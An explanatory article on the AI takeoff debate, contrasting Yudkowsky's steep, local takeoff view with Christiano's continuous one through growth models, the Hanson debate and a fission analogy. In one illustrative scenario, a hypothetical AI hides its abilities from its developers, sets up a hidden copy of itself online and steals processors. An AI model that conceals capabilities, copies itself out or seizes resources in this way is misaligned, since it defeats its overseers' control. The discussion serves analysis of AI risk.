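# Yudkowsky's fast-takeoff view of AI and the moderate view of rapid but continuous progress

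## What "takeoff" means and what the two sides dispute

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how it will go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI to have modest effects on the world until, in a single steep step lasting hours to months, some system becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, holds the best-known moderate view. He also expects very rapid change, but over years, with weaker AI systems transforming the world before the strongest ones exist.

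Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Writers differ on exactly where takeoff starts and ends. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts it at a threshold of ability, often "human-level", and ends it when the AI can control the fate of civilisation. Other writers start it earlier, at the first AI useful enough to transform the economy or to multiply the output of researchers. They get a longer takeoff from the same events, which makes claims about speed hard to compare. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarises Yudkowsky's early position as a takeoff lasting anywhere from a few hours to a few years,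 depending on the starting point.

### Good's argument

The subject began with an argument by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

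Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes this condition, but MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he believed that human survival depended on building it early.

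In this form, the argument does not establish how fast the explosion would be or what shape it would take. It needs the further premise that each machine improves on its designer by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process going. It also starts, unusually, from a machine that already outperforms every human.

In this loop, now called *recursive self-improvement*, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term broadly, covering cases where humans still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon die out. On that reading the loop has already begun, since AI has found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and helps to write the code of new AI systems. If the loop makes AI ability grow at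 an accelerating rate, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. Imagining that the loop starts with a machine beyond all humans, as Good did, makes it natural to picture a sudden jump in ability, while imagining that it starts with programmers using AI tools suggests a gradual rise.

An intelligence explosion and a sudden takeoff are also separate ideas, as AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, points out. Recursive self-improvement could begin gradually, and a sudden takeoff could happen without it. Yudkowsky now thinks that human researchers may produce large enough leaps through ordinary improvements to AI before any system starts improving itself.

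### When, how long, and whether there is a jump

Calling takeoff "fast" or "slow" conflates three questions: how soon powerful AI arrives (its *timelines*), how long the transition then lasts, and whether the transition includes a jump. To distinguish them, suppose a single score measured AI ability, with a competent human researcher at 100 and superintelligence at 6,400, six doublings higher.

If AI reaches a score of 100 in January 2030 and doubles its score every two months, it reaches 6,400 in January 2031. The score never jumps, since each week's best system scores only about 8% more than the previous week's, but the whole takeoff is over in a year. If the same twelve months of growth happened in 2070 instead, a forecaster in 2026 would have to call that long timelines and a short takeoff.

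Or say that AI reaches 100 in 2030, takes ten years to get to 200, and then goes from 200 to 6,400 over a weekend because of one training run. Timelines are short, the transition takes a decade, and it ends in a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a *discontinuity* by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Here that is fifty years, because the jump is five doublings and the earlier pace was one doubling per decade. The measure requires some judgement about which past trend to extend.

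Continuous progress does not by itself guarantee time to react, because it can be much faster than exponential growth. In the simplest model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, ability *A* grows at the rate *kA^r*, where *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, ability still grows continuously but passes every finite level before a fixed date. For example, if *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. The infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the following three months. Nobody expects real ability to become infinite, so the model must fail at some point before that date.

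Whether there is a jump also depends on what one measures. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its impact on the world grows. Alexander illustrates the difference with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate of improvement, all of society changes. In a published chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky readily granted that one can always find some part of the process that was continuous. His claim is about the effects, which is where the two mostly disagree.

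### The quarrel over "fast" and "slow"

The usual labels come in large part from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which contrasts a breakthrough within a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration ("slow takeoff") and argues that the slow kind is likelier. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output now takes around 25 years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore bring the fastest economic change in history, and the pace would then increase further.

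Christiano himself pointed this out, saying that AI changes the world more, and earlier, on the slow view than on the fast one. Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous. Both are right about the timing, but they measure it from different dates. Christiano's claim holds only if one fixes the date of superintelligence and counts back from it, and that date is itself in dispute. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect powerful AI to come later, so measured from the present, their view puts the large impact later too.

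In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the LessWrong writer Raemon argued, with modest confidence, that a "slow" takeoff would on average take less calendar time than a "fast" one. Raemon had long assumed the opposite, but changed position because in a "slow" takeoff the AI of each period helps build the AI of the next, whereas in a "fast" one AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Raemon also objected that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and accepted the older terms "soft" and "hard". Raemon's only objection to "continuous" and "discontinuous" was that they had too many syllables for people to adopt them.

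The terms "soft" and "hard" have a different flaw: they combine how long a takeoff lasts with how abrupt and how local it is. In the *AI Takeoff* entry, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades, while a hard one lasts minutes, days or months and is also abrupt and local. If the steady climb from 100 to 6,400 took eight months instead of twelve, it would be hard by its duration but soft by its steadiness.

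A different objection to "smooth" and "sharp" in the discussion that followed was that the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI far beyond human ability matters most, and that this time can be very short even if progress is smooth. Suppose that training a superintelligence takes 10^34 arithmetic operations and training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33. A growing industry might cover that factor of about three in a year, even if reaching the first transformative AI had taken decades. The counter-proposal was therefore to use "long duration" and "short duration". Others found these terms clumsy and thought the abbreviation "short takeoff" was too easy to confuse with "short timelines". One suggestion was to drop the adjectives and state the unit of time, as in "a months-long takeoff".

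None of these pairs alone identifies Yudkowsky's view, which combines a sudden step with the claim that little in the world changes beforehand. From here on, *steep takeoff* means that combination, which other writers call fast takeoff, hard takeoff or "FOOM" (after the sound of a sudden expansion). *Continuous takeoff* means the moderate view, usually called "slow takeoff", that change will be very rapid but each system will be only somewhat better than the last.

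### From 2008 to the 2025 book

The debate took shape in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people's inventions building on one another across the economy. Yudkowsky expected an abrupt and local process in which one AI improves itself and leaves everyone else behind. According to AISafety.info, both men thought that change would eventually become very fast. Hanson also thought that human-level AI would first take the form of uploaded human brains. In Alexander's judgement, progress in machine learning has made that position less relevant, and Christiano took over the gradualist side with additional arguments in a February 2018 essay.

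Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated Christiano directly; the record appeared that November. They spent much of the debate trying to work out exactly where they disagreed. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so the disagreement is about probabilities, at least on Christiano's side.

The dispute, by then seventeen years old, revived in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would by default lead to human extinction. In a review that month, *More Was Possible*, Collier objected that the book's argument rests on a fast takeoff, which the book barely introduces and never defends. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on one. Collier then conceded that her wording had blurred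 the distinctions between FOOM, fast takeoff and discontinuity, but she still thought the book depended on the premise of a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

### What both sides accept

The two sides share some important views. Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", according to AISafety.info. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that systems this risky could plausibly exist soon, and that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until it is already serious. He expects AI to transform the world unrecognisably within years, rather than decades, of its first large impact, with "a real chance" that this takes only months.

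So a continuous takeoff is not reassuring in itself. Raemon, whom Alexander quotes, thinks it could be the more frightening of the two, because the strategic situation keeps changing after people make their plans.

Christiano says the two sides disagree about what happens before superintelligence exists, and Alexander explains why this matters for preparation. In a continuous takeoff, the upheaval is obvious well before the worst danger. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to get involved, though with so many companies and states taking part, nobody is really in control. In a steep takeoff, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Safety methods must then be ready in advance, without trial and error, and the outcome depends on whoever happens to build the first such system.

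## Yudkowsky's case for a steep takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay portrayed a fast takeoff as economic growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky does not recognise this as his view. In the debate transcript Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), his "mainline" forecast is that growth stays at about 5% a year and "then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds cover only the final attack. The AI takes longer to become capable of it, but this happens inside a research project and would not show up in economic statistics.

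Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a prototype because prototypes are far more advanced than anything a company can sell. Its builders would be trying to make AGI, and their breakthrough might seem to have obvious commercial uses just as they lost control of it. He suggests that the same technology could drive a car properly, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Earlier AI products could make money, but he thinks regulation would keep them from raising world output much.

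One of Yudkowsky's illustrations starts at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where a system helps on a dozen internal experiments and tentatively builds smaller AIs. Its successor works on its own design and becomes substantially better at rebuilding AIs. Researchers give it ten times the computing power and, though only shallowly general itself, it builds a deeply general AI. The new system works out that humans exist and that it should hide its abilities from them. It sets up a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals processors, runs experiments and reaches superintelligence. None of these steps requires a customer, a new factory or a change in the law, so the scenario doesn't depend on anything outside the laboratory growing first.

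### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's 2008 exchange with Hanson centred on the idea that a single project could do this alone. According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two debated it again on stage in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

Hanson also expected fast growth. In an estimate that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Hanson counted perhaps four past shifts to a much faster growth rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From that record he inferred that the next shift would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to month. But he doubted that one AI could grow while everyone else stood still.

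Yudkowsky described the two possibilities as extremes. In the extremely local case, AI designs differ so much that one project's improvements are useless to another, and the leading projects keep their results secret anyway. One AI then finds an algorithm that nobody else has and starts improving itself. Its ability rises most steeply near the end, so a rival only seven days behind faces an AI that can shut it down.

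In the extremely global scenario, AIs are similar enough to trade code and ideas. An AI that discovers something gains more by selling it to thousands of others than by keeping it, just as a novelist sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers. Those who fall behind catch up easily by importing what others have learned, so by the time anyone can solve 90% of a hard problem, somebody else can solve 88% of it. The same kind of catch-up is why China's economy was growing at about 8% a year when Australia's was growing at 3%.

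Yudkowsky thinks that whether takeoff is local or global depends mostly on how much an AI gains by improving itself. He gives an extreme example, which he does not believe himself: if a simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick within those five seconds. Large enough gains make takeoff local whatever the industry's customs. He leaned towards a local takeoff for that reason. But chess programs had improved faster once programmers began sharing their code, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike. Together these persuaded Yudkowsky that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

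Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to extend measured curves, and he distrusted new theories about distant matters that hadn't been tested on familiar ones. Yudkowsky replied with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical pattern may hold only as long as the behaviour that produced it stays the same. Human brains of essentially one design produced every growth curve in the economic record, so those curves might not hold if the brains changed. He also complained that people who reason from past cases each choose different ones. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the history of computer chips, and one online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", all of which have so far been wrong.

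Neither method gave a firm answer. Hanson based his numbers on about four events and assumed that AI belonged with them. Yudkowsky predicted only a direction, "way up", and conceded that he lacked the data for a quantitative forecast. He objected that Hanson's scenario, an economy of copied human minds, left out faster, larger or better-designed minds. In response to a draft of the 2013 paper, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible.

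### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tries to make the argument more exact by treating intelligence as something an agent can invest. An AI can use its thinking to acquire more computing power, build faster computers or find better algorithms, and each of these lets it think better afterwards. The *returns on cognitive reinvestment* are the extra ability it gains for the thinking it invests. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes.

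In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes many times more work than the one before, so millions of artificial geniuses would accomplish little more than one. If the gain is the base-2 logarithm of the work put in, for example, a million units of work yield a gain of about 20. If the AI then puts those 20 units back in, the yield rises by about 0.00003, and the process is effectively over.

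An "intelligence combustion" has returns like those of today's world economy, which grows exponentially as people reinvest what they produce. AIs do a small share of the world's thinking at first and a larger share later, so growth speeds up gradually and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

Yudkowsky expects an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI gets large gains from rewriting its own software or from taking over existing computers. For this to happen, the AI must do much better computer science than its inventors did and benefit from it without waiting for new chip factories. The gains must also continue until it far outthinks humans, and it must then be able to use its intelligence to gain physical power. In 2013, his usual example of that last step was an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses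 them to build molecular machines. By 2021, he was describing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 as good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein structures. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised program, and no takeoff followed, so solving that problem did not require the general intelligence he had imagined.

The speed of reinvestment can matter more than the size of each gain. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year (8,760 hours), the second grows about 6,300-fold. An AI with this choice would edit its code many times before it considered building a factory.

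### What evolution and engineering suggest

None of this shows how large the returns are, and Yudkowsky presented the question as an open problem. He proposed to narrow it down by ruling out answers that conflict with what people have already observed.

Computer chess shows why Yudkowsky would not rely on a single curve. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power raises its rating by only the same amount, which looks like a fizzle. But better algorithms can raise the rating even with less computing power. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. Chip manufacturing also looks better than a fizzle, because the computing power of Intel's chips grew faster than its research spending, which itself grew exponentially. Yudkowsky wanted an underlying model that would fit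 all these cases.

Yudkowsky bases most of his confidence on human evolution. If each step up in intelligence were ten times as hard as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the dates he uses, the later step took about 1.8 million years and the earlier one about 3.2 million.

Yudkowsky uses a result from population genetics to answer the objection that these species are arbitrary markers and that selection on brains may have grown stronger over time. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 770 generations. One that raises it by 0.3% has a 0.6%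 chance and needs about 7,700. Steeply diminishing benefits would therefore have almost stopped the evolution of intelligence.

Brain size supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so once better "algorithms" let a smaller brain do the same work, evolution could have saved energy by shrinking the brain. But hominid brains kept growing, so more thinking must still have been worth the extra energy.

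This is good evidence against the pessimistic view that intelligence always demands exponentially growing resources, but it covers only what natural selection did, and only up to present-day humans. Yudkowsky extends it by arguing that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and that nobody has given a reason why progress should become much harder just past the human level. He also considers whether much of the human advantage came from a one-time step, such as acquiring language and with it the ability to accumulate knowledge. He grants that our ancestors crossed such thresholds but is "extremely skeptical" that none remain, a judgement the fossils cannot settle because it concerns minds that nobody has yet seen.

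He adds that human civilisation is a weaker competitor than one might expect from its population. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team", with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move, and won after 62 moves. On a rough count the team had several thousand times as many synapses as Kasparov, but its members could exchange ideas only through language. AIs, by contrast, could copy skills directly from one to another. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence.

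### When the researchers run on the chips

Yudkowsky's best-known thought experiment grew out of a question he asked Kurzweil. One of Kurzweil's charts showed computing power growing at its historical rate even after a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, and continuing until such a computer had a billion times the brain's power. Yudkowsky asked why the rate should stay the same once minds much more powerful than human minds were designing the chips.

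Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that AIs running on those computers then replace them. The first doubling still takes 18 months. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the same amount of research takes them 9 months. The next doubling takes 4.5 months, and the whole series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so the speed would be infinite after three years.

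The limit arrives after 36 months if the AIs move to faster chips only when each doubling is complete. If they upgrade continuously, it arrives after about 26 months, because their speed then grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is the *r* = 2 case of the growth model in the previous section.

Yudkowsky does not offer either curve as a forecast, since physical limits would stop both. He concludes only that if human researchers can keep up a steady pace, researchers who speed up with their own products should exceed it. To prevent this, chips would have to become harder to improve just as AIs took over the work, and he sees no reason to expect such a coincidence. To argue against extending the old trend, he describes minds that think a million times faster than people. They would live through a subjective year in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death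 of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. He thinks it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next chip.

They might need much of that time to build and test it, however. Yudkowsky acknowledges that particle physics and astronomy depend on scarce instruments, and that faster-thinking astronomers would mostly be more frustrated about telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that in most fields thinking is the scarcer input. He does not expect chips to play much part in a takeoff, because they take years to make and he thinks better algorithms would bring larger gains sooner. He uses the thought experiment because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

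### The chain reaction

Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be an AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but did not think the mediocre AI would give anybody much warning. In their debate, he pointed to nuclear fission, where a tiny change in the material can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At *k* = 0.999, one initial fission leads to 0.999 fissions in the next generation, then 0.999², and so on. The reaction dies out after a total of 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000, fissions. At *k* = 1.001, each generation is slightly larger than the last. After 10,000 generations, the number of fissions per generation has grown about 22,000-fold, and it keeps growing.

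Early measurements would barely distinguish the two cases. After 100 generations, the dying reaction is at 90% of its starting level and the growing one at 111%. Someone who knew *k* could predict the difference with more certainty than someone who only watched the totals. In Yudkowsky's account, Enrico Fermi was safe when he ran the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, because he understood the physics well enough to predict which movement of the control rod would start it, whereas nobody understands AI that well.

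Fermi's reactor also shows that speed depends on more than crossing the threshold. Its multiplication factor was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly because the reaction could not sustain itself without the 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons released immediately had given a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chips or experimental results is like the reactor with delayed neutrons, whereas one that only needs to rewrite its own code can repeat the cycle as fast as it can think.

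The analogy shows that a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. It does not show that AI research has such a threshold, and in the 2013 paper Yudkowsky says that he intends "no argument by analogy". Growth can also be slow just above the threshold. At *k* = 1.001, a doubling takes 693 generations, or about 350 years if each generation is a six-month training run. A steep takeoff requires short generations or a *k* that soon rises well above 1. Yudkowsky expects both, because an AI can edit itself quickly and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. In his view, minds that improve themselves slowly and steadily can exist, but they soon move into the explosive region.

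Yudkowsky thinks the process could start from a weaker machine than the one Good assumed, which surpassed every human. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so an AI that was worse than human computer scientists but tried far more ideas might be enough. At the upper end, he imagines many fast-running copies of a machine equivalent to the mathematician John von Neumann. He argues that if these copies could not build an AI better than themselves, people could not build one either. His median estimate put the starting point well below this level and far above the automatic program-optimising tools of 2013.

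One reader of his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* doubted that self-improvement would work even then. The reader argued that as an AI becomes more complex, the difficulty of understanding it may grow faster than the AI's ability to understand. But the reader granted that the AI could still build a separate, better successor. That would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument as long as the successor could do the same.

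### The core of generality

Yudkowsky's main candidate for what would carry an AI system across a threshold is a *core of generality*, a compact cognitive mechanism that works across nearly all domains. He infers from human history that one exists. Evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, yet people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear plants and spacecraft. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes to those of our ape ancestors. He concludes that some fairly small change in a brain must make it capable in many domains at once.

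In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky describes how a steep takeoff might come about. Developers build an AI with perception, imagination, a stock of concepts, and memory for events and skills, then add the ability to reflect on all of these. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, but the developers can make the AI's 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors, and it can run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. If the AI has more effective brainpower than its designers devoted to creating it, it can design something smarter.

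He thought the AI of 2021 had become broad in a different way. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This lets a network absorb a huge number of shallow patterns from a huge amount of data. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could therefore handle a wide range of text, but he thought it was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He allowed that something might exist between this shallow breadth and the human kind, but said that nobody had seen it yet and that people should not confuse imagining it with knowing about it.

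The intermediate stage has since become harder to dismiss. By 2025, Yudkowsky's institute wrote that AI was already speeding up software development, including AI research, and that progress in machine learning seemed to have brought AI of full human generality within reach. He had said that nobody had seen systems that were this useful but still short of a takeoff. These systems show that AI can advance a long way without the sudden change he associated with finding the core, though they don't rule out that there is still a core to find.

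Yudkowsky also gave Christiano a less demanding version of the idea, in which the decisive system might simply be "the first thing that scaled with compute", meaning one that keeps turning additional computing power into greater ability. It would start as a promising small result. Its owners would then use perhaps 100 times as much computing power, and that single spending decision would produce as much progress as ordinarily takes years. Language models were already improving with more computing power when he said this, so he presumably meant a system whose deeper generality scaled with it.

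This could produce a large lead only if rivals had not already made the same investment. Yudkowsky thinks such gaps are normal in the history of technology, and he borrows the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for valuable ideas that most people have not yet noticed. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. He says the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first atomic pile were unusual prototypes off to one side of much larger industries. He could imagine AGI coming from the center of the investment boom, but thought it somewhat less likely.

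It is hard to say what evidence for the core of generality would look like before it was too late to matter. Christiano asked whether the standard graphs of performance against scale would look different as a system acquired it. Yudkowsky replied that the dangerous technology might at first make little difference on existing tasks and might improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring. A smooth graph would therefore not be evidence against him, which makes the core the least testable part of his case.

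### What the view does not claim

In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky offers his stories as counterexamples to the inference that if a system with 95% of the technology exists, then a system with 95% of the effect exists too. He objects that readers often treat one of the stories as the foundation of his whole position and think they have refuted it when they find an implausible detail. One consistent story in which the inference fails is enough to refute the inference, but it shows only that a steep takeoff is possible. His reasons for thinking it likely have to come from his arguments about the returns on reinvestment and the core of generality.

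Yudkowsky also accepts that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find precursors that pointed towards the decisive system. Fermi's reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not planes that already flew 80% more slowly.

Yudkowsky thinks the years before a takeoff could look smooth. He wrote that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending straight-line trends where they had them, and that his own scenario looks like business as usual until the world starts to end. He told Christiano that he would be only mildly surprised if, ten years on, AI was a big deal and AGI had still not arrived. By then there might be self-driving cars, much better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. His model did not rule out even a year of 10% world economic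 growth because of AI, although he agreed that such a year would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

He is similarly flexible about how long the takeoff lasts. In 2013 he wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". In 2021 he thought an AI that was mediocre at self-improvement might come a month, or possibly an hour, before one that was great at it. He thought the difference hardly mattered because people could not do much in either amount of time.

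His pessimism does not depend on the speed of takeoff. Several times in 2021 he granted Christiano some gradual development for the sake of argument but said everyone would still die. The 2013 paper was milder. It described a hard takeoff as neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, with the outcome depending on what the AI was trying to achieve.

### Later revisions

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had been wrong in one important respect. He judged that from 2015 to 2020 AI had become capable more abruptly, and with simpler and more general methods, than even he had expected. His examples included AlphaGo and GPT-3. He places forecasts on a line from Hanson's expectations to his own, and he thought events had fallen beyond his own end of it, so by his account his opponents had been more wrong than he was. Christiano disagreed, saying that as far as Yudkowsky's views implied anything about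 those years, they had been "much more wrong than right".

By 2025 he and his colleagues were making the case with less emphasis on a hidden prototype. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) focuses on the leading AI companies, which openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. It expects AI as general as a human to lead "quickly" to superintelligence, but does not specify how many hours or months that would take.

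Part of the argument is that AI tends to pass through the human range without stopping. In three days, for instance, AlphaGo Zero went from having no skill at the board game Go to playing better than any human. MIRI also notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that an AI can be given more computing power by connecting more processors, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Recursive self-improvement could speed up progress further. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones to fall well outside the human range, so there may never be a period when AI is simply "human-level".

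MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, so MIRI concludes that such an AI would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week.

The next paragraph of the same document retracts much of this. Developing technology requires tests, and thinking 10,000 times faster does not make the tests run 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster would not make grocery shopping 100 times quicker. The two hundred years are therefore years of thinking, and the progress they yield depends on how much experimentation the AI can do without. MIRI expects it to need few tests, as designers of space probes do, and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes because experiments on them run quickly. The calculation also describes an AI that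 is already superintelligent. It supports MIRI's belief that humans would lose a conflict with such a system, but does not estimate how long it would take to get from human-level AI to that system.

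## The moderate view: rapid change without a jump

Christiano also expects the last stage of progress to superintelligence to be very fast, so his case against a steep takeoff concerns the period before it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short 2018 forum post, he noted that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him about this and admitted that he did not really understand their view. The post linked to *Takeoff speeds*, his essay explaining his own.

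### The basic argument

The essay starts from how people develop technology in general and treats AI as one more case. Its basic argument has four premises:

1. For most technologies, it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version than how to build the full version.
2. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI.
3. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one.
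4. The slightly worse AI will be almost as valuable, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

If all four are true, the world will already have changed radically by the time the incredibly intelligent AI exists.

The first premise is plausible partly because a product can be worse in many ways. It can cost more, run more slowly, break down more often or handle fewer kinds of task, and its developers need only one of these compromises to work. Suppose a company wants an AI that can replace a research engineer for $10 an hour. An AI that does the same work for $1,000 an hour would be a worse version, and the company could probably have it sooner.

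The third premise depends not only on the first two but also on the fourth, that the worse version is worth having, because otherwise people won't stop to build it. A critic who could show that slightly weaker AI is nearly worthless would therefore weaken the argument in two ways, because companies would have little reason to build it and it would have little effect on the world if they did. Yudkowsky aims most of his criticism at the fourth premise.

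Christiano thinks history supports him, since worse versions of a technology have usually come before better ones. He regards nuclear weapons as probably the best counterexample, but says the physics gave strong reasons to expect a jump there. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He also expects AI's usefulness to improve steadily because developers are all working on it, though features of a technology that nobody is working on can change abruptly.

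The same argument applies to each earlier AI. If a slightly worse AI comes before the best one, then an AI slightly worse than that comes earlier still. If each AI has 80% of the value of the next, the AI five steps before the best one has about a third of its value, and the AI ten steps before has about a tenth. Anyone watching from the start would therefore see value rise steadily.

But the four premises do not determine how much time separates the steps. Ten steps would take a decade if they came a year apart, but less than a year if they came a month apart. The basic argument is only against a jump, and it would hold equally well if takeoff were too fast for anyone to react. In 2018 Christiano estimated that the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would probably be years, rather than months or decades, but he needs other arguments to support that estimate.

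### Why a "slow" takeoff brings change sooner

Christiano's claim that AI affects the world sooner if takeoff is slow follows from the fourth premise. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in 2040 whichever side is right. In a steep takeoff, the economy in 2038 is still growing at about its usual 3% a year, and the AI products on sale are useful but not much more. In a continuous takeoff, the best AI in 2038 is only somewhat weaker than the best in 2040, so the economy might already be growing at 30% a year, and armies with the latest AI might already outclass armies without it. Yudkowsky objected to holding the date of superintelligence fixed, as this comparison does.

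Continuous progress would also make it harder for one project to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In a steep takeoff, the first project to build AGI gets this advantage almost automatically, because nobody else has anything comparable. Its rivals in a continuous takeoff would have AI that is nearly as good. Christiano grants that a twelve-month lead might still be decisive, but by then the world would be moving so quickly that gaining one would be about as hard as building aeroplanes thirty years before anyone else.

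### The four-year doubling test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By the same reasoning, he expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He chose output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

Output that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in *n* years if (1 + *g*)^*n* = 2. At 3% a year, roughly the normal rate today, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%.

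Yudkowsky accepted the test on the condition that an AI consuming the solar system within days would count as the first one-year doubling. On those terms, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. So the test separates the two men's views, although the point where they divide may surprise people.

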